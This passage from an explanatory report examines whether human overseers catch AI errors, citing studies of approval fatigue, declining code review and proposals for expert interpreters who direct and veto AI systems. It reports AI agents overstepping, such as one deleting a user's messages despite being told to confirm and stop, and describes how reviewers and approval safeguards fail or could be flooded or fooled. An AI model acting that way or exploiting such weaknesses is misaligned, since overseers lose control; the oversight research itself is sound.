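The hiring company could do so anyway by slipping ten strong but invented applications with misleadingly low scores into a batch and counting how many the recruiter rescues. A colleague could also reread a sample of the applications without seeing her decisions, and the results could go to a manager who isn't under pressure to fill the vacancy quickly. If the recruiter rescues only three of the ten, the company might give her more time, change what she sees on the screen or stop using the software for rejections. But a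 recruiter who knows that a colleague will check her work may take less care, so the company would have to test the whole arrangement, including the colleague.

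## Do human overseers catch the errors of AI systems?

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 20 of them wrong. An overseer reviews them all, catches 8 of the errors and wrongly overrides 5 per cent of the 980 correct decisions. That leaves 12 of the original errors and adds 49 new ones, so the total rises from 20 to 61.

Oversight reduces the number of errors only if the overseer removes more than they add:

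error rate × catch rate > share of correct decisions × false-override rate

In the example, the left side is 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.008, so the false-override rate must stay below about 0.8 per cent. That allows seven wrong overrides among the 980 correct decisions, because an eighth would cancel the benefit.

The condition gets harder to meet as the system improves. If the same overseer checked a system that was wrong 200 times in 1,000, they would catch 80 errors and add 40, and the total would fall to 160. This overseer breaks even when the system's error rate is about 11 per cent. If a company switches to more accurate software, an overseer who used to reduce the total number of errors may therefore start to increase it, even if they work the same way as before.

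This assumes that all errors are equally bad, but they often aren't. The overseer in the first example prevents 8 errors and causes 49, so the review is still worthwhile if a prevented error would have done more than about six times as much harm as a wrong override. That is plausible for a programming agent, where refusing a harmless command wastes a minute and approving a harmful one can delete a database. In hiring, a wrong override can deny a good applicant the job, just as a mistake by the software would.

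In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) measured how often people block an assistant's unwanted actions and how often they allow its necessary ones. The participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the unwanted ones and allowed 94.1 per cent of the necessary ones.

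Approval clearly helped here, because the assistant overstepped so often. But if only 2 per cent of an agent's actions were unwanted and both rates stayed the same, a person approving 1,000 actions would stop 12 of the 20 unwanted ones and refuse 58 necessary ones. That makes 66 mistakes, compared with 20 without approval. The rates would probably change, since people who rarely see an unwanted action may come to refuse very little, making fewer false refusals but also catching fewer unwanted actions.

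### Are people and AI better together?

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together performed better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, or 0.64 standard deviations) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

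When people were more accurate than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54). One set of researchers found both patterns using the same experimental design. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews, compared with 55 per cent for people and 69 per cent for the combination. The AI was also right 73 per cent of the time at identifying birds, but people scored 81 per cent and the combination 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI's answer over their own.

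These averages hide wide variation between experiments, and the AI systems tested are now more than three years old. AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks, so more reviewers may now be less accurate than the system they check, as the people judging hotel reviews were. But average accuracy is a poor measure of how well reviewers prevent rare disasters. A reviewer who slightly lowers a system's overall score could still be worth having if they reliably stopped decisions that would kill someone.

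Governments have mostly required human oversight without evidence that overseers catch errors. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some require that officials keep their discretion, and the strictest call for "meaningful" oversight. Green found little research supporting any of these approaches and a good deal against them.

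Some of that research comes from real use. London police who checked the matches of a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often overrode risk-assessment software when it recommended releasing defendants before trial, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Green also mentions a more encouraging case in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors.

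Green argues that an agency should have to show in advance that its algorithm is suitable and that the planned oversight works, and that the public should be able to review and reject the plan. If officials distrust an algorithm so much that they expect people to override it constantly, Green thinks they should improve it or stop using it. Green doesn't conclude that governments should let the software decide alone.

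### Checking a biased recommendation

The European Commission's research centre tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination, which is one of the main reasons EU law requires them. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each professional made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done.

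About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest received advice from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the fair AI and the generic AI equally often. Without AI, they tended to favour women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into discrimination against women. The fair AI didn't remove bias based on nationality, partly because participants overrode its advice in favour of the applicants they preferred.

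The participants often rejected the AI's advice. Even when it graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. Their choices still reflected some of the AI's bias. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission unit that summarised the results, concluded that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The tasks were artificial, so the size of the effect in a real personnel office could be quite different.

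### Finding out why an error got through

An overseer may fail to stop an error because they didn't look properly, didn't know enough to recognise it, had a reason to let it pass or had no authority to intervene. These failures of attention, knowledge, incentive and authority need different remedies.

An organisation can often find out why a reviewer let an error through by going back over the case with them. If they see the mistake when given ten quiet minutes with the case, the problem was attention. If the decision still looks right to them, they lack knowledge or information. A reviewer who noticed the error at the time and said nothing probably had a reason, such as the penalty for overrides that the loan officer faced. If the reviewer objected but the decision went ahead, they lacked authority. Reviewers may not admit to keeping quiet, so the organisation should also check whether they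 override less often when doing so takes extra time or loses them money.

### Approving everything

Failures of attention are the best documented. Green explains that people with automation bias either overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm or follow its wrong advice despite evidence against it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made both kinds of error, at rates of around 55 per cent, even when the information they needed was available to check.

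Catching AI systems' errors has become an everyday problem because AI agents ask for so many approvals. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of these requests. This doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent of requests if 99 commands in 100 were harmless. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents for approval. A plan sets out the whole approach, while permission requests may interrupt the user hundreds of times a day. The comparison is imperfect, since users may reject a harmless plan just because they want something else.

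Anthropic also measured the catch rate directly. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these results to promote an automatic check that replaces most of the requests, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. The decline over a session looks like fatigue, but it could partly be because testers who clicked without reading got through more requests. Yan's participants did much better, but they saw only 18 actions, each described in plain language.

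Many users respond by switching the approval requests off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an earlier Anthropic study of the same agent. New users let it run without approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of work steps compared with 5 per cent for new users. In the terms used earlier, they moved from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop oversight.

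That may be a sensible use of their attention, as long as they can undo what the agent has done by the time they notice a problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) shows what happens when they can't. It analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often automatic approval is harmless.

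### Twice as much code to review

Software companies keep detailed records of who checked what, so they are a good place to study what happens when AI produces more work than people can review. Developers submit each set of changes as a pull request, which a colleague normally reads before the changes become part of the product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief had asked staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. It analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The total number of pull requests had tripled, but the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each had about twice as many to review.

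The share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of careful attention and to have given little of it to the extra work.

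Yet the share of changes that developers later reverted (undid) fell slightly. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, since we would expect developers to have reverted more changes if weaker review had let through many that visibly broke the product.

But developers revert a change only after they notice a fault and decide that reverting is the best response. A security hole may stay hidden for years, and code that is merely hard to maintain may never be reverted. Developers can also repair a fault with a new change. He and colleagues looked for such repairs and found that in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the company's code. They couldn't see which files the fixes touched, so they treat the result as only suggestive.

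Even when the share of changes that developers revert stays stable, the number of reverts grows as they produce more changes. If developers revert 2 of every 100 changes and their output rises from 100 to 200, customers may encounter 4 bad changes instead of 2. At this company, He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose by a factor of about 1.4, while all changes rose by a factor of 1.8.

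Above all, the revert rate doesn't show whether human review was working. AI reviewers went from checking about 19 per cent of changes to 84 per cent by the end, and they may have caught the faults that people no longer looked for. The AI-written code may also have contained fewer faults to begin with. Or human reviewers may never have caught many of the faults that lead to reverts, in which case the company lost little protection when they stopped commenting. To find out, the company could give experienced engineers plenty of time to check a random sample of accepted changes, then compare the faults they find in changes that a person had reviewed with those in similar changes that no person had.

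Other companies show a similar decline in review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. For changes with detectable AI use, the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower. By June 2026, reviewers were writing 36 per cent as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes, and 46 per cent as many on other changes, as they had on all changes in early 2024. So reviewers were reading the other changes less carefully too, unless many of these contained AI-written code that the researchers couldn't detect.

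*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most AI-assisted changes in open-source projects were closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. The pattern was reversed for changes made without AI.

### Knowing what to look for

Paying closer attention doesn't help users who can't tell what they are approving. In 31 of the reports about mishandled files, the approval request gave the user too little information to make an informed decision. It typically showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code that file contains.

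Overseers also need to learn whether their decisions were right. Without feedback, a recruiter can override good advice for years without knowing it. In follow-up interviews, the recruiters and bankers in the Commission's experiment complained that they got no feedback on their own decisions or the AI's, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

Automation may also erode the knowledge that overseers start with. Green traces this concern to Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that automating part of a job can make the rest harder and cause people's skills to deteriorate. The person left in charge has to handle the difficult cases but no longer practices on the easy ones.

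The World Economic Forum's article applies the same argument to AI. Its example is a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and may gradually become less able to notice what a contract has left out. According to the article, better AI makes this worse, because people hand over more of the work and have fewer chances to practise.

MIT researchers Armstrong and Shah (2026) found that companies increasingly ask professionals to supervise tasks they used to do themselves. Their study of work with generative AI, also called *Humans in the Loop*, reports early evidence that people who complete a task with AI sometimes don't retain the knowledge involved. It also found that AI can help people learn by showing them gaps in their knowledge.

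None of this evidence measures how much skill overseers lose. The World Economic Forum's article shows that AI has improved quickly on difficult tests, not that people have got worse. To measure skill loss properly, researchers would test how well people do the task without AI, let some of them use it for several months, and then test everyone without it again. If skills do fade, the results of Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who used to be better than the AI, like the people identifying birds, could start making the results worse, as the people judging hotel reviews did.

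The World Economic Forum's article recommends regular practice without the AI system, just as pilots practice flying without autopilot. This uses up some of the time AI was supposed to save. It also doesn't help newcomers who never learned to do the job by hand, unless their training includes a period of doing so.

### Reasons to stay silent, and buttons that don't work

Some overseers notice a problem but don't act on it. In the interviews and workshops that followed the Commission's experiment, participants saw themselves as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. They put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. Only 13 people, all volunteers, took part in this stage, but their attitude is hardly surprising, since they are paid to protect their employer's interests.

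Incentives can also discourage people from checking AI output. Armstrong and Shah warn that workers can use AI to produce impressive work that contains errors or hides their lack of understanding. At the company that doubled its output, management counted accepted pull requests, so a reviewer who spent an hour finding a subtle fault added nothing to the count and delayed a colleague who was trying to raise it.

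Failures of authority are rarer in experiments, because researchers nearly always give participants an effective veto, but they do happen in practice. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It started deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. She was paying attention, understood what was wrong and wanted to prevent it, but nothing enforced her instructions. Gaube and colleagues consider this kind of arrangement especially dangerous, because it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

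Giving overseers more formal power wouldn't have helped in most of the other studies. Anthropic's testers could already refuse the dangerous command, and the judges could already follow the advice to release people. Strengthening the right of override after every oversight failure is therefore likely to fix the wrong problem.

### Which remedies work?

Training is the most common remedy, but the evidence for it is weak. Green cites a research review that found automation bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the system's output. The warning in the Commission's experiment didn't make people less likely to follow the biased AI. Training may still help if it teaches people how a particular system fails, but a general reminder to stay alert probably achieves little.

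Designers often try to help reviewers by showing how confident the AI is or explaining its answer. In the analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, neither made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Some of the studies Green cites found that explanations made people trust wrong advice more. An explanation can sound convincing even when the answer is wrong, and it doesn't give the reviewer an independent way to check the answer.

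Giving reviewers the right evidence looks more promising. An agent may ask to copy customer records into a spreadsheet and later ask to upload a spreadsheet to a shared folder. Each request looks harmless to a reviewer who has forgotten the other. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested approval screens designed for this problem. Showing reviewers the relevant history accounted for most of the reduction in unsafe approvals. A summary of what the action would lead to was associated with faster decisions and better understanding, and may have reduced unsafe approvals further, but the size of this further reduction was very uncertain.

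Reviewers who saw the summary also approved slightly fewer harmless requests, which is the drawback described in the opening calculation. A confidently worded but wrong summary could mislead them, and *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* recommends testing this next with deliberately faulty summaries.

Another approach is to ask people less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a safeguard that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. Routine requests use up the attention that a dangerous one needs, so safety is highest when the safeguard sends only some actions for review.

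Anthropic's figures can illustrate this. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions, 5 of them dangerous. A reviewer who sees all 500, and catches 17 per cent of the dangerous ones among the first 50 and 5 per cent after that, will stop about 0.3 of the 5 on average. If a filter instead sends the reviewer only 40 actions and misses one of the dangerous ones, the reviewer sees the other four while fresh and stops about 0.7 of them on average. That is more than twice as many, despite the filter's mistake, but still a terrible result.

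Companies are moving toward selective review. The *Singapore Consensus* reports that Microsoft wants only uncertain or higher-impact actions to go to a person. OpenAI's Operator agent asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. However, selective review depends on how well the filter picks out the actions that need a person's attention, and Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to flood reviewers with requests or disguise harmful actions behind harmless-looking summaries.

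Yan's experiment didn't find a benefit from sending people fewer approval requests. In one group, an AI model approved 8 of the 18 actions and passed the rest to the participants, including all seven unwanted ones. These participants blocked 53.9 per cent of the unwanted actions, slightly less than those who were asked about every action. A session of 18 actions may be too short for anyone to get tired.

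A third group in the same experiment set standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. The share of overreach they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who approved each action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them, and they then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions they saw. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel protected. Yan also added some participants to this group later without random assignment, so the groups may have differed from the start. Still, the result is evidence against rules that mostly postpone the decision. It is weaker evidence about firm limits such as the refund agent's daily ceiling, which don't rely on anyone's judgement at the time.

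A forced delay, which keeps the "approve" button inactive for several seconds, might help reviewers who click too fast but would recognise the danger if they stopped to read. It won't help people who don't understand the command, and across hundreds of requests a day it could lead more users to turn approvals off. None of the experiments described here tested a forced delay.

Armstrong and Shah suggest planting errors at random, like the hiring company's invented applications, and rewarding reviewers who stay vigilant. They don't report testing whether this works. Anthropic's experiment shows that planted errors can be used to measure how often reviewers catch mistakes, but it doesn't show that people become more careful when they expect such errors.

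Measuring reviewers' performance is useful in itself, provided the test has enough cases. If a reviewer catches 8 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 60 per cent. The employer also has to plant correct decisions that look doubtful, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch all 20 errors. In the opening example, even a false-override rate of 1 per cent was too high, so the test would need several hundred correct decisions, rather than 20 or 30, to show that a reviewer is good enough.

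## Could expert interpreters direct and constrain AI for everyone else?

Most people can't check the work of a powerful AI system, and many of the overseers in the experiments couldn't either. One possible answer is to have trained specialists do it on everyone else's behalf. An expert interpreter is a specialist with four functions: working out what a system is doing, explaining it to others, setting its task, and limiting or stopping it. Expert interpreters could probably catch mistakes that an untrained user would approve, but the case for giving them final authority is much weaker than the case for consulting them.

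Different people can perform the four functions. A weather forecaster works out what the models predict and explains it to the public, but the mayor decides whether to evacuate the town.

"Expert interpreter" describes a role that has no established title or founding text in governance research. Researchers mostly discuss its functions under other names, such as auditing, review and human oversight. For example, *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the Canadian government's public register of its AI systems, found that the government expects trained staff to interpret the systems' outputs and make the decisions themselves, which is much of what an expert interpreter would do.

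### Who uses the word "interpreter"?

In *Limits of Truth*, Pesce (2026) comes closest to using "interpreter" for the whole role, and predicts that "colleges of interpreters" will stand between the most capable AI systems and their users. These licensed professionals would consult a system only under set conditions, and someone else would have to approve their interpretation before anyone acted on it.

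This idea is modeled on ancient Rome, which kept a collection of prophecies, the Sibylline Books, in a stone chest under a temple. A small college of officials could consult the books only when the Senate ordered it, for instance after a plague or a military defeat. The officials debated what the obscure passages meant and recommended an action, which needed the Senate's approval. The arrangement lasted for centuries, which shows that it was stable but doesn't show that the advice was good.

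Other writers use the word "interpreter" for people with less power. Kwak (2026), in *When AI Becomes Routine*, calls Korean commentators on the board game Go "public interpreters of AI output". Go programs have outplayed the best humans for years, so commentators translate the programs' judgements for viewers. One explained that one line of play would bring the chance of winning to 55 per cent, but that a human couldn't really play that way. Commentators can add this context because they know the game well and can see the program's analysis.

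Many people who have to explain AI decisions have neither access to the system nor power over it. *Frontstage Mediation Work* (2026) studied drivers on a shared-ride service whose software chose the routes. When passengers asked why the car had turned off, the drivers couldn't see the software's reasons, so they offered plausible ones, such as that another passenger had joined. Finance workers in *From Tool to Agent* had a similar problem. One couldn't explain why an AI system had approved one customer and refused a friend in a very similar situation. The study calls such a worker an "explainer-of-record", someone who answers for a decision without fully understanding it or being able to repair it. An expert interpreter would need access to the system and some power over it to avoid the same position.

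### Accountants for algorithms

The oldest of the detailed proposals dates from 2013. *With Big Data, we are creating artificial intelligences that no human can understand*, an excerpt from Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier's book *Big Data*, describes how the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin helped the electricity company Con Edison predict which manholes might catch fire. Rudin's program started with 106 predictors, and she could tell managers why it ranked the manholes as it did. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier ask what she could have said if the program had used 601 predictors that together made it more accurate, though most barely mattered individually.

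They propose a new profession of "algorithmists", experts in computer science, mathematics and statistics who would promise to be impartial and keep secrets, as accountants do. Algorithmists would review the choice of data and model and the interpretation of the results. In a dispute, they would have access to whatever had produced the decision.

External algorithmists would resemble auditors. A court or regulator could call them in, or a company could hire them to certify a product such as fraud-detection software. Individuals, such as someone refused a mortgage, could also go to them for help, much as they might go to a lawyer. Algorithmists who failed to meet professional standards could be sued.

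Internal algorithmists would work for the company whose systems they check. They would review an analysis before it went live and be the first contact for anyone it harmed. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier acknowledge that an impartial employee may sound like a contradiction, but they cite Germany's in-house data-protection representatives, who they say have served both their employers and the public since the 1970s.

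The proposal covers how algorithmists would interpret and explain a model much better than how they would stop one. Algorithmists would review an analysis before it goes live, which suggests they could veto it, but Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier don't explain what happens if managers want to launch anyway. They also hope the profession will regulate itself and so head off stricter laws. Accountants can check a company's books against detailed rules, and algorithmists would need similar rules for checking models.

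### An AI that has to teach before it acts

In *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2023), OpenAI co-founder John Schulman considers a future in which AI is better than people at nearly every job. Companies run by AI would be faster than those run by people, so there would be strong pressure to hand decisions over to AI. Schulman proposes a "leash" that requires the AI to get a person's approval before any consequential action, such as making a very large payment or firing someone.

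To approve an action, the person would have to understand why the AI proposed it and what its benefits and drawbacks are, so just clicking "OK" wouldn't count. The AI might therefore have to teach them the background, and could even quiz them to check that they had understood.

Using expert interpreters addresses one of the main reasons approval fails, which is that people approve things they don't understand. There is some evidence that AI can teach experts something new. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes research that extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from the program AlphaZero, which can then be taught to grandmasters. But grandmasters already know nearly everything other people know about chess. A manager who has to approve an unfamiliar medical or engineering plan would start with much less knowledge of the field.

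The lessons would also take time. If an AI running a company made 30 consequential decisions a day and each took 40 minutes to teach, the lessons would take 20 hours a day, or two and a half people working full time. Schulman expects pressure to drop the requirement because it slows things down. He thinks an even more serious flaw is that regulators might use such approvals to protect jobs. He compares this to New York's subway, which he says still has conductors because their union lobbied for them.

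Letting the AI set the quiz has another weakness, because a person can answer every question correctly and still not know what the lesson left out. The leash also depends on the AI to enforce it, which makes sense only if the AI already does roughly what people intend. Schulman assumes it does, so the proposal is mainly about keeping people in charge of well-behaved AI.

### Many systems with limited jobs

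In *The Open Agency Model*, Eric Drexler proposes changing how AI is organised so that people have less to interpret. He would replace the single opaque agent, which makes a plan in private and then carries it out, with an "open agency". In an open agency, some AI systems propose different plans, others criticise and compare them, and others carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with a budget and a schedule. Separate systems monitor the results so that people can revise the plan.

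The follow-up article, *Role Architectures*, states that "choice is a human function" and that AI supports it by evaluating and explaining the options. Each system normally starts each task afresh, and no single proposal or action should have very high stakes. The systems can then make occasional serious mistakes without causing a disaster.

The expert in this arrangement reads an AI's plans rather than the model's internals. Drexler argues that people need to understand a proposal more than the process that produced it. A plan has to be clear enough for another system to carry out, and Drexler considers a badly explained plan a good candidate for rejection. Reading plans is a much more realistic job for the interpreter, but a clear plan can still contain a harmful step that nobody recognises.

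Readers of Drexler's article objected that an open agency might be too slow to stop a hostile AI and too expensive to compete with a single agent. One also asked what it adds to an ordinary organisation whose staff use AI tools. It probably adds a strict separation between planning, judging and acting, which many organisations would otherwise abandon to save time. Drexler wrote in 2023, when the leading language models mostly answered prompts. Companies now run them as agents, so designers have to impose that separation deliberately.

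### Fixed procedures written by AI

Luca Rivelli, a philosopher at the University of Padua, argues in *A Soft Landing into the Singularity* (2025) that advanced AI should be kept away from the controls altogether. He argues that pilots and surgeons use checklists because people are unpredictable, and that language models are unpredictable too, so it would be odd to hand one a nuclear power plant. He wants the AI to write a deterministic program instead, which always gives the same result from the same starting point and inputs, or a step-by-step procedure for people to follow.

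In the process Rivelli calls "mediated control", the AI writes a program in separate modules and explains the purpose of each one. Experts test the modules individually and together, and verify the most critical parts by mathematical proof where they can. Elected bodies, or voters in a referendum, then decide whether to use the program. If they approve it, ordinary computers run it while people monitor it for surprises.

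The most valuable part of this proposal is that it separates the experts who check the program from the public bodies that decide on its use. Determinism helps with testing, but it doesn't make a program correct, since a bad rule gives the same bad result every time. Rivelli also concedes that some deterministic programs behave in ways nobody can predict without running them, and that a program for a very complex system could become too intricate for people to understand. Experts could then ask the AI to explain the program, but they would be relying on the system they were supposed to check.

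### What the experts could see and stop

The proposals give their experts quite different powers, and most leave open who would choose them.

| Proposal | What the expert sees | What they may order | What they may veto | Who appoints them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmists (Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier) | Data, models and results, with full access in a dispute | Not specified | The launch of an analysis (internal), or a certificate (external) | The employer, a client, a court or a regulator |
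| Leash (Schulman) | The AI's explanation of what it wants to do | Not specified | Any consequential action | Not specified |
| Open agency (Drexler) | Rival plans, criticism of them and progress reports | Goals, budgets and revisions | Any plan, or its next step | Not specified |
| Mediated control (Rivelli) | The program, the reasons for its design and test results | Goals, specifications and corrections | Programs that fail the tests, while public bodies decide on use | Not specified for experts, while voters choose the public bodies |
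| Colleges of interpreters (Pesce) | The output of a restricted system | Not specified | Not specified, but others must approve any action | Not specified, but they need a licence |

### A cheaper way to power a city

An invented example shows what an interpreter might do. A city needs 900 megawatts (MW) on summer evenings. A gas plant in the city produces 300 MW, and two power lines bring in the rest, carrying 300 MW each. Each line can carry 600 MW indefinitely, or 800 MW for 15 minutes. If one line fails, the other can carry the full 600 MW, and the city keeps full power.

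An AI system proposes leaving the gas plant off, which would save the grid company €30,000 an evening. The two lines would then carry 450 MW each. If one failed, a large battery would immediately supply 200 MW, and the other line would carry the remaining 700 MW. The gas plant needs 10 minutes to start and the battery stores enough energy for 15, so on paper the city would never lose power.

The company's interpreter is an electrical engineer who also knows how such planning systems fail. She checks what the plan depends on and finds that it assumes a full battery. She phones the battery's owner, who says he sells power in the early evening, so the battery is often half empty by eight o'clock. A half-empty battery would last only seven and a half minutes. The remaining line would then have to carry 900 MW for the next two and a half minutes, which would make it shut down and the city lose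 power.

She vetoes the plan and tells the company's directors that it works only when the battery is nearly full, which they can understand without following the calculation. She then tells the AI to find the cheapest plan that always keeps 12 minutes of power in the battery. Under the new plan, the company pays the owner €8,000 an evening to hold that much back, so it saves €22,000 instead of €30,000.

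She also limits how the company uses the new plan. As Rivelli would recommend, a simple fixed program controls the gas plant and starts it whenever the battery falls below the 12-minute reserve. Following Drexler's advice to take small steps, the company tries the plan for two weeks in mild weather, when the city needs less power. Control room staff can return to the old arrangement at any time.

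Without the engineer, Schulman's leash might not have prevented the mistake. The AI could have taught a manager how the lines and the battery work, then asked how long a full battery lasts. The manager could have passed that quiz without hearing about the evening sales. This could have happened even if the AI hid nothing, because it may never have received the owner's sales records. A second AI reviewing the plan from the same files would probably have missed the problem too. The engineer found it because she questioned an assumption and could look for the answer outside those files.

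### Does expertise justify a veto?

The argument for giving experts authority over AI is short:

1. Mistakes by powerful AI systems can do great harm.
2. Only trained people can detect these mistakes in time.
3. Therefore, trained people should have a veto over what the systems do.

The claim about harm is true of a city's power supply but not of most things people use AI for. A wrong restaurant booking is easy to fix, so it doesn't need an expert. The argument therefore supports a veto only over actions that are dangerous or hard to reverse. Sometimes only one kind of decision needs human review. *AllotNet* (2026), an AI system for allocating humanitarian aid, can queue cases for human review but isn't allowed to reject anyone by itself, so a person checks the decisions where a mistake could leave someone without help.

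People without training can also detect the mistakes. The battery's owner had no training in AI but knew the crucial fact. Software can also check some results without expert judgement. Pesce gives the example of an AI-generated construction that in 2026 disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A small proof-checking program confirmed the result. But such a program checks only whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions. A correct proof that the city keeps its power when the battery is full would not have revealed that the battery was half empty.

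Even experts may be unable to judge other results. Pesce uses the term "discernment horizon" for the point beyond which a person can't tell whether an answer is right. As AI improves, its answers pass the public's horizon, then that of ordinary professionals and finally that of the leading specialists. Experts are most useful for answers that they can still judge but the public can't. The argument assumes that this range of answers exists. How far research can extend it is a separate question.

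The argument also depends on the unstated premise that experts' vetoes prevent more harm than they cause. In 2016, AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that expert commentators thought was probably a mistake. Players now study it as one of the most important moves in the game's history, but an expert with a veto might have blocked it. This is the same problem as false overrides in the experiments, where people less accurate than the AI tended to make its results worse. Interpreters would have to show that they can tell a bad plan from a merely unfamiliar one.

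Expert interpreters also need a reason to use their judgement honestly. *Escaping the "Interpreter's Trap"* describes the position of American judges who use COMPAS, software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. A judge who follows a high-risk score can point to the science if anyone complains, but has to justify departing from it personally. Explaining the score can make this worse, because an explanation such as "prior arrests" gives the judge a convenient reason to cite without showing that the score is right.

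Pressure from managers could stop the grid engineer's vetoes from reflecting what she knows. If they ask her to justify every €30,000 she costs them, she may approve a plan she doubts and attach the AI's report. If they blame her only for blackouts, she may veto everything unfamiliar.

### Knowing the risk and deciding whether to take it

Being honest and usually right doesn't automatically entitle an expert to decide. Suppose a line fails during the risky hours on one summer evening in 2,000, and the battery is half empty on half of all evenings. If the two are unrelated, the original plan would cause one blackout in 4,000 evenings and save €120 million over that time. In purely financial terms, the plan is worthwhile if a blackout costs less than that.

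An engineer is the right person to estimate how often the power would go out under a city's electricity plan. She has no special knowledge of how much the city should pay to protect people who depend on medical equipment at home, or whether shopkeepers should bear a risk so that electricity bills can fall. People who accept all her estimates could still disagree about the plan.

Expertise therefore supports a right to be heard and, when time is short, a right to stop the system until someone else can decide. The engineer should be able to halt the plan at eight in the evening without calling a meeting. The directors, the regulator or the city, depending on who answers to the people at risk, should decide whether it stays halted for the rest of the summer.

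Organisations may not keep even this limited veto for long. *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates* sets out the argument that companies and states will gain an advantage from AI that doesn't have to wait for human decisions, especially once it makes better strategic decisions than people. A grid company with a local monopoly can wait for its engineer, but a trading firm that waits for a person may lose business to a rival that doesn't.

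The number of experts is another limit. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* reports an argument by the economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu that as AI makes text, images and code easier to produce, people's capacity to check them becomes the scarce resource. If the engineer needs two days for each plan, she can review about 110 in a working year of 220 days. An AI system could produce that many in a morning, so a person or program has to decide which ones reach her, and so controls much of what she can veto.

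### A priesthood nobody can check

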